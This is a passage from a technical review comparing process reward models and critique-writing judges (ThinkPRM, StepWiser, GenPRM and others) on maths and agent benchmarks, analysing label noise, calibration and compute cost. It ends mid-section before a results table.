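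In the original tests, QwQ-32B-Preview and OpenAI's o1-mini, when prompted to write critiques, had F1 scores of 71.5 and 87.9, while a 7B classifier trained on PRM800K had 56.5. Zheng and colleagues credit the critics' chance to "think" before answering. But these critics were also different models from the classifier, and QwQ was much larger. When the classifier's own base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, was prompted to write critiques, it scored only 19.9, even with a majority vote over eight of them, far below the 56.5 it reached as a trained classifier.

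Classifiers have also improved. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a score of 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a later classifier, slightly above QwQ-32B-Preview in the same comparison. The classifier writes nothing itself, but a prompted language model produced some of its training labels, so it may have benefited from reasoning written during labeling.

Khalifa and colleagues report much higher F1 scores for ThinkPRM-14B, 87.3 and 85.7 on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, but apparently on an easier task. Their judges say yes or no to the whole solution and need not locate the error. The random baselines, 39.1 and 32.7, support this reading. In the OlympiadBench part, 33.9 percent of solutions are free of errors. A coin flip that tries to pick these out has a precision of 0.339 and a recall of 0.5, so

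$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.339\times0.5}{0.339+0.5}\approx0.40$$

The same calculation for the other part, Omni-MATH, gives 0.33. Random guesses at the position of the error would score far lower, so ThinkPRM's scores are not comparable with the 71.5 and 73.5 above. ThinkPRM's scores also measure only whether a solution contains any error, which is coarser than whether each step is correct.

An untrained judge's score can also depend heavily on what the prompt asks it to write. On OlympiadBench, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 50.6 when asked for critiques and a single verdict, 65.4 when asked to find the first bad step before giving the verdict, and 40.1 when asked to label every step.

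### The comparison with the classifier

The classifier trained on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K, about 88 times as many as in ThinkPRM's 1,000 training chains. ThinkPRM still scored up to 8 F1 points higher on ProcessBench. On 200 Omni-MATH problems, where prompts such as "Let me double check" made ThinkPRM reconsider its verdict, the lead grew to 15 points.

Other tests used the scores to select solutions. The last column converts each lead into a number of problems.

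| Test | Problems | ThinkPRM's lead | In problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, guided search (1.5B judges) | 100 | about 5 points | 5 |
| PhD-level physics, choosing among solutions | 86 | 8 points | 7 |
| Programming, choosing among solutions | 200 | 4.5 points | 9 |

Of these tests, guided search comes closest to measuring step value. The software samples four possible next steps for each unfinished solution, keeps the highest-scoring ones and repeats. A judge does well if it ranks unfinished solutions by their chance of reaching a correct answer. ThinkPRM's lead is encouraging, but it is only about five problems, and the test depends only on the order of the scores. Khalifa and colleagues did not compare the scores themselves with rollout estimates.

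ThinkPRM's advantage was largest on difficult problems (levels 3 to 5 of 5 in maths and the harder three of four groups in physics), although the 100 maths problems were spread over five levels, so the result for any one level rests on few cases. This pattern fits the argument that writing lets a judge do computation it can't do in one go, but Critic-RM's gains were larger on safety than on reasoning.

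Since ThinkPRM was trained only on maths, the physics and code results could mean that written reasoning transfers better to new subjects. They could also come from its small training set. When Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM on 65,000 chains instead of 1,000, it improved on maths but got somewhat worse on other subjects. The classifier was trained on 98,000 maths solutions and may have lost generality in the same way. A classifier trained on 1,000 solutions would make the physics and code comparison fairer, but Khalifa and colleagues report results for one only on ProcessBench.

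The two judges share a base model but differ in many other ways. ThinkPRM was trained on text written by a 32B teacher, and it typically writes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens before it scores. Its base model was already good at reasoning in text, an ability the classifier cannot use. The 8,000-label figure also excludes the labels needed to reject unsuitable chains. As with CLoud, there is no rationale ablation. Khalifa and colleagues could have run one by appending the yes-or-no question before ThinkPRM wrote anything, preferably after some training in answering directly.

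*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also finds that judges that write make better use of limited training data. But when solutions are short and step labels are clean, it finds step classifiers competitive, and they take less compute to run. This suggests that part of ThinkPRM's advantage is in learning from few examples, so writing may not help a judge that has plenty of good labels.

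### Generative Verifiers, an earlier comparison

ThinkPRM builds on *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), which compared three judges of whole solutions. The first was a conventional classifier. The second, GenRM, scored each solution by the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" The third, GenRM-CoT, did the same after writing out its reasoning.

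GenRM is a useful addition because it changes the readout without adding any writing. It picked better solutions than the classifier did, and GenRM-CoT improved on it further. The first improvement can't come from written reasoning, since GenRM doesn't produce any. It may come from the readout, or from the fact that GenRM also trained on writing correct solutions. The further improvement is better evidence for writing, though GenRM-CoT had extra help as well. For the maths tasks, it learned from rationales by Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had a reference solution to consult. Its score was also an average over 32 separately written rationales $v^{(i)}$:

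$$\bar r(x,y)=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v^{(i)})$$

Using GenRM-CoT to choose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73 to 93.4 percent. Much of this gain comes from having many solutions to choose from, which helps any competent judge.

One example shows what writing can add. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20 percent off for buying both, and a solution charges $8 for the pair instead of $16. The classifier scored this solution 0.999. GenRM-CoT calculated the price of the bundle, found the mistake and scored the solution 0.0015. Noticing the error and predicting failure both call for a low score here because the final answer is wrong, unlike in the jacket example, where the agent could still fix the error.

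### Filtering chains by the final answer

ThinkPRM's training chains had to match the human label at every step. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a looser filter, similar to the one in *Generative Verifiers*, which checks only that the verdict on the last step agrees with whether the final answer is right. The looser filter kept 128,000 chains, while the strict one kept 65,000. In guided search, a 1.5B judge trained on the larger set did substantially worse than one trained on the smaller set.

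The likely reason is that the looser filter accepts chains with false verdicts on earlier steps. If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, a chain that marks every step correct will pass. In the MATH part of ProcessBench, which uses the same kind of competition problem, 18.8 percent of solutions with a right answer contained an error.

The looser filter accepts or rejects a whole chain of verdicts based on one final answer, while a rollout estimate samples new continuations from each step, so this result is not an argument against training judges on success rates. Khalifa and colleagues suggest replacing the human labels with rollouts but did not try it. StepWiser, which is trained with reinforcement learning, uses rollouts.

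### Scores near 0 and 1

Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that ThinkPRM's scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1. They attribute this partly to reading the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which are usually very high or very low. The reasoning chain probably contributes too. After a chain that marks every step correct, "yes" is almost the only consistent answer, even if another chain for the same solution would have marked a step incorrect.

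Extreme scores do little harm when the task is to find errors, because a step either contains an error or doesn't. Step values, on the other hand, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose they are spread evenly over that range, and a judge always knows whether a step's value $q$ is above one half but can only report 0 or 1. Its mean squared error is

$$\int_0^1 \min(q,1-q)^2\,dq=\frac{1}{12}$$

A scorer that returns 0.5 for every step has the same error, since $\int_0^1(q-\tfrac12)^2\,dq$ is also 1/12. By this measure, the judge is no better than that constant scorer, even though it correctly classifies whether each step is more likely than not to lead to success.

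This matters whenever a system acts on the probability itself. Park and colleagues, for instance, use calibrated success estimates to decide how many solutions to sample. A score of 0.99 on a step whose true value is 0.6 would make such a system stop sampling too early.

Averaging over several chains restores some intermediate scores. In another example from *Generative Verifiers*, the classifier gave 0.827 to a solution that simplifies an equation wrongly. One of GenRM-CoT's rationales identified the error and ended in "No", but the average across all of them was 0.438, so the others must have been divided. Averaging also helps ThinkPRM. In guided search, using four chains instead of one improved accuracy by more than 5 points.

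But the average reflects the judge's uncertainty about whether there is an error, which may have little to do with the chance of success. In the jacket example, nearly every chain would mark the agent's choice of size L as an error, so the average would stay near 0 even though the step's value is 0.7. Fixing this would require training the judge on success rates.

Direct scorers also have calibration problems. Park and colleagues found that leading process reward models often overestimate the chance of success. In Qiao and colleagues' experiments, a scorer with a numerical output layer overestimated more on unfamiliar problems. Khalifa and colleagues give no calibration figures for either of their judges, so it isn't clear which would estimate step value more accurately.

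### Interference between step labels

Another weakness is what Khalifa and colleagues call "step label interference". After ThinkPRM has judged one step wrong, it becomes more likely to judge later steps wrong too. This hardly affects ProcessBench results, because the task is only to find the first error. It also doesn't affect the verdict on a whole solution if the first error is real, since one error makes the solution flawed.

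The steps after a mistake are often the most interesting ones for step value. Suppose the shopping agent opens the basket, sees size L and changes it to M. The chance of success rises from 0.7 to nearly 1, which makes this one of the best steps of the run. A judge still influenced by its earlier verdict would score it too low. If developers used that score as a training reward, training would do less to reinforce correcting mistakes. False alarms also do more harm, because one step wrongly marked as bad lowers the scores of those that follow.

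The training chains may be partly responsible. Khalifa and colleagues instructed QwQ to stop once it had found an incorrect step, so ThinkPRM's training data probably included few sound steps that came after a bad one. Training on longer chains that cover recoveries might reduce the problem. Judging each step in a fresh chain, without the earlier verdicts, might also help, but would take more compute.

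Judges that don't write critiques also have trouble with recoveries. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* finds that process reward models systematically miss recoveries from earlier mistakes, and recommends outcome reward models for solutions with such recoveries. But an outcome reward model grades the finished output, so it can't value a step while the agent is still working.

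### Spending the same budget on more answers

Even if writing makes a judge more accurate, the computing time might do more good elsewhere. In maths, the simplest alternative is to sample more solutions and take the most common final answer, which requires no judge at all. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this kind of voting with judges that write. If a written verification is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ verifications each cost

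$$C(S,V)=S(1+\lambda V)$$

in units of one solution. With their fine-tuned judges, $\lambda$ was 2. Verifying a solution 32 times therefore costs as much as sampling 64 more solutions.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the written judge matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But when Singhi and colleagues included the computation used for verification, the judge needed eight times as much computation as voting to match it. The table shows the same comparison for other models, each of which both solved and verified.

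| Model | Problems | Computation needed to match voting | Gain over voting at a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

Voting works better at small computation budgets, but it stops improving after about 128 solutions for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, and from then on a judge that writes critiques can improve on it. The judge helps most on hard problems, where the right answer may be in the minority. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, the fine-tuned Llama judge almost doubled the success rate of voting, at 256 times the computation. Fine-tuned judges needed up to 16 times less computation than prompted ones to reach the same performance.

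Unlike the work above, *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares a written judge with a direct scorer. The scorer is a 1.5B classifier trained for the study, and the judge is Heimdall, a 32B model that writes long verifications. Another 32B model supplied the solutions. On AIME 2025, picking the solution with the highest classifier score out of 32 gave 60.8 percent accuracy, worse than voting (66.6). Combining the two methods, by adding up the classifier's scores for each distinct answer and choosing the answer with the largest total, gave 68.8 percent. A variant that penalizes rare answers gave 69.1.

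Montgomery and colleagues then gave this combination and Heimdall equal compute budgets, which included generating the solutions. With two verifications per solution, its best setting, Heimdall overtook the classifier with voting at $2.2\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations per problem, about the compute needed to generate 35 solutions. Measured in time on a single GPU, the crossover came at 22.5 minutes. With only one verification per solution, Heimdall never caught up within the 128 solutions tested.

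Because the two models differ in size, this comparison is a weaker test of writing than it appears. Verifying 32 solutions once took Heimdall nearly 76 times as many operations as the classifier, but Heimdall also has about 21 times as many parameters. If operations grow in proportion to size, Heimdall would need only three or four times as many as a 32B classifier. That classifier would need more operations than the 1.5B one but would probably be more accurate, so the crossover could move in either direction. Writing increases time by a larger factor than it increases operations, because a model has to produce its text one token after another.

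Both experiments also used models from 2024 and early 2025. Montgomery and colleagues note that the crossover depends on the solver, the size of the judge and the dataset, so their thresholds are not a reliable guide for stronger models.

Voting requires separate attempts whose answers can be compared, such as numbers, so it doesn't help an agent that has to decide now whether its last click was a mistake. For agents, the computation used by a written judge could instead go to rollouts from that step, if the environment allows them. A judge that uses as much computation as eight rollouts would then have to be more accurate than the estimate those rollouts give. However, an agent's rollout may involve dozens of actions, and many environments, such as a live web shop, can't be returned to an earlier state. In those cases, a few thousand tokens of reasoning may be a more efficient way to estimate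 the step's value, provided that the reasoning improves the estimate.

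## StepWiser: a written-reasoning judge trained on estimated success rates

StepWiser learns from rollouts, whereas ThinkPRM learned from steps that people had marked right or wrong. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sampled continuations from each step of a maths solution, counted how many reached the right answer, and turned the counts into training labels. These labels are closer to step value than those of any critique-first judge discussed so far. The experiments also include a judge that had the same kind of training but wrote no reasoning, a comparison missing from the work on CLoud and ThinkPRM.

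### From solutions to labels

Estimating the value of a step requires deciding where the step ends. Xiong and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation, because splitting at blank lines often separates a sentence from the equation it introduces. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to write their solutions in chunks. This reduced the average solution from nearly ten chunks to six or seven, and the models solved as many problems as before. Fewer chunks require fewer rollouts, but labeling with the 7B model still took about 14 days on eight GPUs.

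Each model continued its own solutions. After chunk $i$ it wrote $M=16$ complete continuations, which give the estimate

$$\hat Q_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j$$

where $r_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this fraction a soft label. StepWiser doesn't train on it directly. The judge can answer only "Positive" or "Negative", so Xiong and colleagues tried three rules for converting the fraction into one of the two.

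Abs-Q labels a chunk positive if at least one continuation succeeds. Rel-Ratio divides a chunk's estimated success rate by the previous chunk's and compares the ratio with a threshold $\gamma$. Rel-Effective, which adapts an idea from Setlur and colleagues, adds a bonus or penalty for the change in $Q^\mu=1-(1-Q)^4$, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. After some tuning, Xiong and colleagues chose $\gamma=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.4$ for the 1.5B model and $\gamma=0.7$ and $\alpha=0.8$ for the 7B model.

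StepWiser motivates the two relative rules with two example steps. One raises the chance of success from 10 to 50 percent, and the other lowers it from 60 to 55 percent. Abs-Q labels both steps positive. The table applies all three rules with the 7B settings, and its last two columns give the quantity each rule compares with its threshold.

| Rule | Positive if | 10 to 50 percent | 60 to 55 percent |
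|---|---|---|---|
| Abs-Q | $\hat Q_i>0$ | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Rel-Ratio | $\hat Q_i/\hat Q_{i-1}>0.7$ | 5.00 | 0.92 |
| Rel-Effective | $\hat Q_i+0.8\,(\hat Q^\mu_i-\hat Q^\mu_{i-1})>0$ | 0.97 | 0.54 |

All six labels are positive, so the relative rules don't separate the two steps either. The 1.5B settings give the same result. The relative rules do catch large losses. If the chance starts at 60 percent, a chunk gets a negative label under Rel-Ratio when the chance falls to 42 percent or less, and under Rel-Effective when it falls to about 24 percent. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would separate the two steps. Xiong and colleagues tried that value but chose a lower one. Sampling noise is a likely reason.

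### How often noise flips a label

The standard error of a rollout estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{Q(1-Q)}{M}}$$

With sixteen continuations, this is 0.075 for a true value of 0.1 and about 0.12 for a true value of 0.55 or 0.6. A relative rule uses two estimates, each with its own error. For the step from 60 to 55 percent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4+0.55\times0.45}{16}}\approx0.17$$

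or more than three times the drop itself. Reducing it to half the size of the drop would take about 780 continuations per chunk.

The next table shows how often noise alone would turn a positive Rel-Ratio label negative, calculated from the binomial distribution for sixteen independent continuations before and after the step.

| True chance of success | Flipped at $\gamma=0.7$ | Flipped at $\gamma=0.8$ |
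|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 percent | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 60 to 55 percent | 21% | 35% |
| 10 to 10 percent | 37% | 38% |

The labels are least reliable on hard problems. If the chance of success stays at 10 percent, a harmless chunk gets a negative label more than a third of the time. In another 19 percent of cases, none of the sixteen earlier continuations succeeds, so the ratio's denominator is zero and the label depends on how the programmer chose to handle that case. A threshold of 1 would make labels for small changes less reliable. It would correctly count the drop from 60 to 55 percent as negative, but noise would reverse that label 32 percent of the time.

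Xiong and colleagues argue that their labels should be reliable because the underlying estimates are unbiased. Each $\hat Q_i$ is unbiased, but a label obtained by comparing a ratio of two noisy estimates with a threshold is not. The right label is still the more common one in all three rows of the table, so a judge that sees enough similar chunks can learn the right verdict, though the noise slows learning.

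Du and colleagues handle noise differently, by pooling the continuations from neighboring steps. To do this, they treat the value as constant over stretches of a solution and search the whole series of estimates for jumps. They chose this method because they found that testing each step separately produced many false positives when a solution had hundreds of steps. They count a jump only if the probability that it exceeds 0.1 is at least 95 percent.

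### Rewarding the right verdict

StepWiser reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis, and then gives its verdict. Its reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples four judgments of the same chunk and reinforces those with rewards above the group's average. StepWiser has no reference critiques to imitate, so a gain from writing can't come from a teacher's explanations, whereas in CLoud or ThinkPRM it might.

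The reward limits what the judge can learn about value. If a chunk has probability $p$ of carrying a positive label, the verdict "Positive" earns $p$ on average and "Negative" earns $1-p$. The best policy is to give the more likely verdict, whether $p$ is 0.55 or 0.99. A squared-error penalty, like the Brier score, would instead reward the judge for reporting the chance of success. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) proves that, for predictions made throughout a task, the predictor with the lowest expected squared error is the value function. A judge like StepWiser could therefore learn step value from the same rollouts if it reported a number and its reward penalized squared error.

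The judge is also instructed to check whether the new chunk contains "any explicit errors" rather than to judge its value, although the reward depends on success rates. Suppose the wrong jacket size from the earlier example lowered the chance of success from 95 to 70 percent, a ratio of 0.74. A judge that called the step an error would be rewarded at $\gamma=0.8$ but not at $\gamma=0.7$.

One published example shows that checking a chunk for errors can differ from forecasting whether the solution will succeed. In the problem, Cindy's maths and science books weigh 2 pounds each, meaning one book of each kind, but the solution wrongly assumes two of each. The next chunk gives only the weight of the English book, 3 pounds, and StepWiser approves it. The verdict is reasonable because this chunk adds no mistake, and under Rel-Ratio a chunk that leaves a low chance of success unchanged should be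 positive. But the solution is still heading for a wrong total. The judge's analysis also repeats the false claim that there are two maths and two science books, so a reader who relied on it would miss the mistake.

Xiong and colleagues also had to balance the labels. With the 1.5B model, 70.2 percent of chunks were positive under Abs-Q and 56.5 percent under Rel-Ratio, so a judge that always output "Positive" would earn most of the available reward. To prevent this, they discarded positive examples until the two classes were equal, which distorted the base rate. If a judge trained on balanced Abs-Q labels gives a chunk a 50 percent chance of being positive, the same evidence implies a 70 percent chance in the original data. This doesn't matter when only the verdict is used, but it would bias any probability read from the judge.

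### With and without writing

The main test was ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first error in a solution. The ablations below all use Rel-Ratio labels, and the scores are averages over the benchmark's four parts.

| Training | Writes first? | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | No | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Supervised, on its own successful judgments | Yes | 23.1 | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | No | 34.3 | 47.9 |
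| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 36.2 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, unbalanced labels | Yes | not reported | 47.9 |

The third and fourth rows best isolate the effect of written reasoning, because they share a base model, labels and a training algorithm, and both judges output a verdict. Written reasoning adds 1.9 points at 1.5B and 12.6 points at 7B. Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's stronger reasoning, which is plausible, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

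In the main comparison, the written-reasoning judge scores 60.5 and the supervised classifier 35.7, but the two also differ in training method. About half of that gap appears when reinforcement learning replaces supervised training and the judge still writes nothing. The supervised classifier also receives each solution as a conversation with one chunk per turn, while the other judges receive each chunk as a separate task. The appendix gives the same 7B classifier a score of 38.7 instead of 35.7, so small differences between these judges deserve little weight.

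For the second row, the judge wrote its own analyses, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those that reached the right verdict. It did slightly worse than the classifier. In this experiment, writing helped only when combined with reinforcement learning. ThinkPRM did well after ordinary fine-tuning, but it learned from a 32B teacher's critiques, and its main version was larger and already a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning may matter most when a small model has to learn from its own analyses.

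Breaking down the 7B results shows where written reasoning helped. I averaged the published accuracies over the benchmark's four parts.

| 7B judge | Flawed solutions | Clean solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Writes first, balanced labels | 58.9 | 62.8 |
| Writes nothing, balanced labels | 39.8 | 61.8 |
| Writes first, unbalanced labels | 35.8 | 72.8 |

Xiong and colleagues describe a general decline when the judge doesn't write out its reasoning, but writing made it much better at locating mistakes in flawed solutions and hardly better at recognizing correct ones. Without balancing, the judge began labeling steps "Positive" too often, which raised its accuracy on correct solutions and lowered it on flawed ones.

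StepWiser is trained on estimated success rates, but the benchmark tests step correctness by asking for the first error. The 7B results are consistent with this mismatch. StepWiser scored 53.8 with Abs-Q, 60.5 with Rel-Ratio and 61.9 with Rel-Effective, and labels based on a sharp drop in success rate suit a test of where a solution goes wrong. At 1.5B, however, the three rules scored within 1.4 points of each other.

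Xiong and colleagues also measured how often the judges matched rollout-based labels on held-out chunks, which is closer to measuring step value. With the 1.5B model and Rel-Ratio labels, the judge that wrote out its reasoning was more accurate than one trained with the same reinforcement learning that wrote none. With Abs-Q labels, which depend on a chunk's value and not the change in value, StepWiser's lead over the supervised classifier was fairly small. Xiong and colleagues suspect that balancing the labels limited StepWiser's performance there. Both kinds of label are yes-or-no, so a judge can match them perfectly without distinguishing a value of 0.2 from one of 0.9.

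### GenPRM, a similar judge with a teacher

A few months before StepWiser, *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also trained a judge to write about steps labeled by rollouts. The judge writes an analysis and a short program that checks the step, runs the program, and then scores the step by the probability it assigns to "Yes". The labels come from 32 to 128 continuations, with the most on the hardest problems. A step counts as correct if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it.

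Two details of the training make these labels differ from the value under the original policy. First, a general model wrote the solutions, but a specialized maths model wrote the continuations. Second, QwQ-32B, which supplied the written analyses, also judged every step for errors. The researchers discarded any solution where one of its verdicts disagreed with the rollout labels, which removed about half the data. This filter tends to remove cases where an error does little damage, such as by lowering the chance of success from 95 to 85 percent. It makes the labels cleaner for finding errors but less informative about how value differs from correctness.

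Zhao and colleagues also trained a direct version of GenPRM on the same data without the analyses or programs. On ProcessBench, the direct 7B judge scored 60.0 and GenPRM scored 75.2. Both judges score a step by the probability of "Yes", so the scoring method doesn't explain the 15.2-point gap. The teacher might explain it, since only GenPRM learned from QwQ's analyses.

Little of GenPRM's gain comes from running code, which could also have given it information that wasn't in its input. Voting over eight samples, the judge scored 79.3 with the written analysis alone, 79.9 when it also wrote a program, and 80.5 when it ran the program.

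Another variant nearly fills the missing cell in the two-by-two design. Zhao and colleagues had the fully trained GenPRM write only a program, without an analysis, and did not run the program. The score fell to 61.5, barely above the direct judge's 60.0. So training on analyses helped little unless the judge also wrote one. But GenPRM had always written an analysis in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format. A judge trained only to write programs scored higher under the same conditions, at 64.2.

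GenPRM's experiments also support tolerating small losses when assigning relative labels. The judge scored 75.2 when a step could lose up to a fifth of the previous success rate without being labeled negative, and 72.3 when any measured loss made the label negative. Noise in the estimated success rates would produce this pattern, because a step that changes nothing will show a small loss almost half the time.

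GenPRM's critiques helped two language models revise their maths answers. Over three rounds of revision, the models' average accuracy rose from 45.7 to 51.5 percent with GenPRM's critiques, but only to 46.1 percent with their own.

### Searching with the judge

If a judge helps a model choose better steps, its verdicts must have some connection with step value. Xiong and colleagues tested this by letting StepWiser review each chunk as the model wrote it. If the judge rejected a chunk, the model wrote another from the same point, up to five times. Let $A$ be 1 if the judge accepts a chunk and 0 if it rejects it. Ignoring the limit on attempts, the average improvement in the value of a chunk is

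$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[Q]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,A)}{P(A=1)}$$

where the chunks are alternatives from the same starting point. Rejecting chunks at random would achieve nothing, however many the judge rejected. A gain in final accuracy is therefore indirect evidence that the verdicts follow value, whether or not they identify the first error.

| Judge during search | 1.5B solver | 7B solver |
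|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 57.4% |
| Supervised classifier, Rel-Ratio | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| StepWiser, Rel-Ratio | 36.9% | 63.3% |

These are average accuracies on two sets of maths problems. The classifier gave most of the improvement, and StepWiser added about two points, a much smaller lead than on ProcessBench. The results don't separate the effect of writing from that of reinforcement learning, because Xiong and colleagues report no search results for the judge that had reinforcement learning but wrote nothing. They also don't compare the methods using equal amounts of computation. StepWiser writes an analysis of every chunk, including those it rejects, and the same computation could have been used to generate more solutions and take a vote.

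The data-selection experiment is weaker evidence. The judge scored solutions that had already reached the right answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on those with the highest average chunk scores. The resulting models solved 62.5 to 63.0 percent of test problems, compared with 61.7 to 61.9 percent when the classifier scored the solutions and 60.9 percent when selection used only the final answers. With 500 problems in one test set and 1,000 in the other, each average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a one-point lead could be chance. A preference for tidy, error-free solutions could also produce that lead.

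### Scoring judges against success rates

A direct test would compare each judge's predicted success rate with fresh rollouts. Qiao and colleagues did this for scorers that write nothing. They sampled 16 continuations from each step of solutions to problems with images and calculated Brier scores against the resulting success rates. A standard scorer averaged 0.209 over four benchmarks. Always answering 0.5 would score at most 0.25, so the standard scorer leaves a lot of room for improvement. Their own method, which combines several output heads and deliberately favors the lower predictions, reduced the average to 0.173. Value estimates can therefore improve without any writing, and a critique-first judge should have to beat scorers like this one.

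*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between judges that reason in writing and judges that give a score directly. It studied critics, the models that estimate value during reinforcement learning. The critics estimated the chance that one fixed model, Qwen3-8B-Base, would solve a maths problem from a given partial solution. A direct critic returned a number at once, while a generative critic reasoned in writing and then gave an integer from 0 to 10, which the researchers divided by ten. They measured the squared error of both against the average result of several continuations, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds.

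The direct critics had similar errors at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and their results varied sharply between seeds. The generative critics were more accurate, improved more with size and varied less. This is the best available evidence that writing can make a judge more accurate about step value itself. The integer scale reduces accuracy only slightly, because rounding to the nearest tenth adds at most 0.0025 to the squared error, far less than the 1/12 for a judge limited to 0 and 1.

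Shan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. A transformer that answers in one pass performs a fixed number of sequential operations, and some value functions are probably too complex to compute that way, whatever the model's size. Writing intermediate results removes this limit. This is a more formal version of the argument from computation, but it applies to exact answers in the worst case, so it doesn't establish that a direct critic must estimate the value of ordinary maths solutions badly.

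The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning. The generative critic first learned from reasoning written by GPT-5 and was then trained by reinforcement learning on actual outcomes, while the direct critic trained only on outcomes. The generative critic's prompt also states the size and average success rate of the model that will continue. With a single fixed model, a direct critic can learn that average from its training data, so the hint probably explains little of the difference. Even GPT-5 estimated value poorly when it lacked information about that model, so strong reasoning doesn't replace that information.

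The evidence for agents is more indirect. *SRR-Judge* (2026) rates the steps of agents that answer questions by searching, and compares the ratings with whether the final answer was right. Fine-tuning raised the correlation, and judges were more accurate on later steps than on early ones, but every correlation stayed below 0.5. The study doesn't compare judges with and without written reasoning, and it uses one outcome per run instead of rollouts.

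A low correlation with single outcomes is also hard to interpret. Even a judge that knew every step's exact value $Q$ would have a correlation with the outcome $Y$ of only

$$\mathrm{Corr}(Q,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{sd}(Q)}{\mathrm{sd}(Y)}$$

If half of all first steps have a value of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, the highest possible correlation with the final outcome is 0.4. By the last step, most values are close to 0 or 1, so the limit is much higher. The rise in correlation from the first step to the last may therefore reflect how much of the outcome is still undecided, and not only how well the judge evaluates the steps.

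## RewardPrediction: judges of agent progress with reasoning switched on and off

Most of the comparisons so far between writing and non-writing judges used maths solutions. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes one on agents. The same language model scored an agent's progress after every step, once with reasoning and once without, and reasoning reduced the error in all five environments tested. However, these scores estimate how much of the task the agent has completed, whereas StepWiser's labels come from rollouts and so reflect the chance of success.

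### 2,454 runs, half of them random

The RewardPrediction benchmark contains 2,454 runs in five text-based environments. Agents do household chores in AlfWorld, school science experiments in ScienceWorld, online shopping in WebShop, stacking puzzles in BlocksWorld and text-adventure quests in TextWorld. After each step, a judge reads the goal and the history so far and returns a score.

Half of the runs are successes by experts, who in WebShop were human shoppers. The target rises by the same amount at every expert step, so after step $t$ of $T$ it is

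$$r_t=\frac{t}{T}$$

In one AlfWorld task, the agent must put a hot potato on a dining table. The expert needs six steps, so finding the potato has a target of 0.17, picking it up 0.33, and so on up to 1. Shen and colleagues also add up to three random steps to the beginning and end of each expert run. The random steps keep the environment's own reward, which is usually zero before the task is done.

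The other half are failed runs in which the agent acts at random, and their target is zero at every step. Shen and colleagues discard a random run if it overlaps with any part of an expert run, because the agent might have made progress by accident.

### What the error measures

Shen and colleagues measure error with the EPIC distance, a measure of how much two reward functions differ. In the simplified form they use, it depends only on the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the judge's scores and the targets:

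$$D=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{1-\rho}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=1-2D^2$$

A distance of 0 means perfect correlation, 0.707 means no correlation, and 1 means perfect negative correlation. Qwen3-14B without reasoning had an average distance of 0.424, which corresponds to a correlation of $1-2(0.424)^2\approx0.64$. The true average correlation can be somewhat lower because Shen and colleagues averaged the distances rather than the correlations.

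Correlation ignores scale, so the benchmark doesn't test calibration. A judge whose scores are all exactly half the target has an error of zero.

Shen and colleagues can't have scored the random runs on their own, because the targets in those runs never change and a correlation with a constant is undefined. They probably pooled the steps of each success with those of its matching failure. The result for their simplest baseline, which assumes that progress is proportional to time in every run, whether expert or random, supports this guess. For pooled pairs of long, equally long runs, the baseline's correlation with the targets is $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, which gives a distance of 0.53, close to the published 0.540.

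If the pooling is as it appears, much of the score depends on telling an expert from a random agent. Suppose a judge gives 1 to every step of the expert run and 0 to every step of the random one. Its scores contain nothing about how progress changes within a run, but their correlation with the targets is

$$\rho=\sqrt{3/5}\approx0.77$$

which is a distance of about 0.34. That is slightly better than Qwen3-14B managed with reasoning.

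### The same model with and without reasoning

The table gives the EPIC distance for the main judges (lower is better). The model gpt-oss-20b is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI with adjustable effort. The last row shows a small scorer that Shen and colleagues trained on examples from all five environments.

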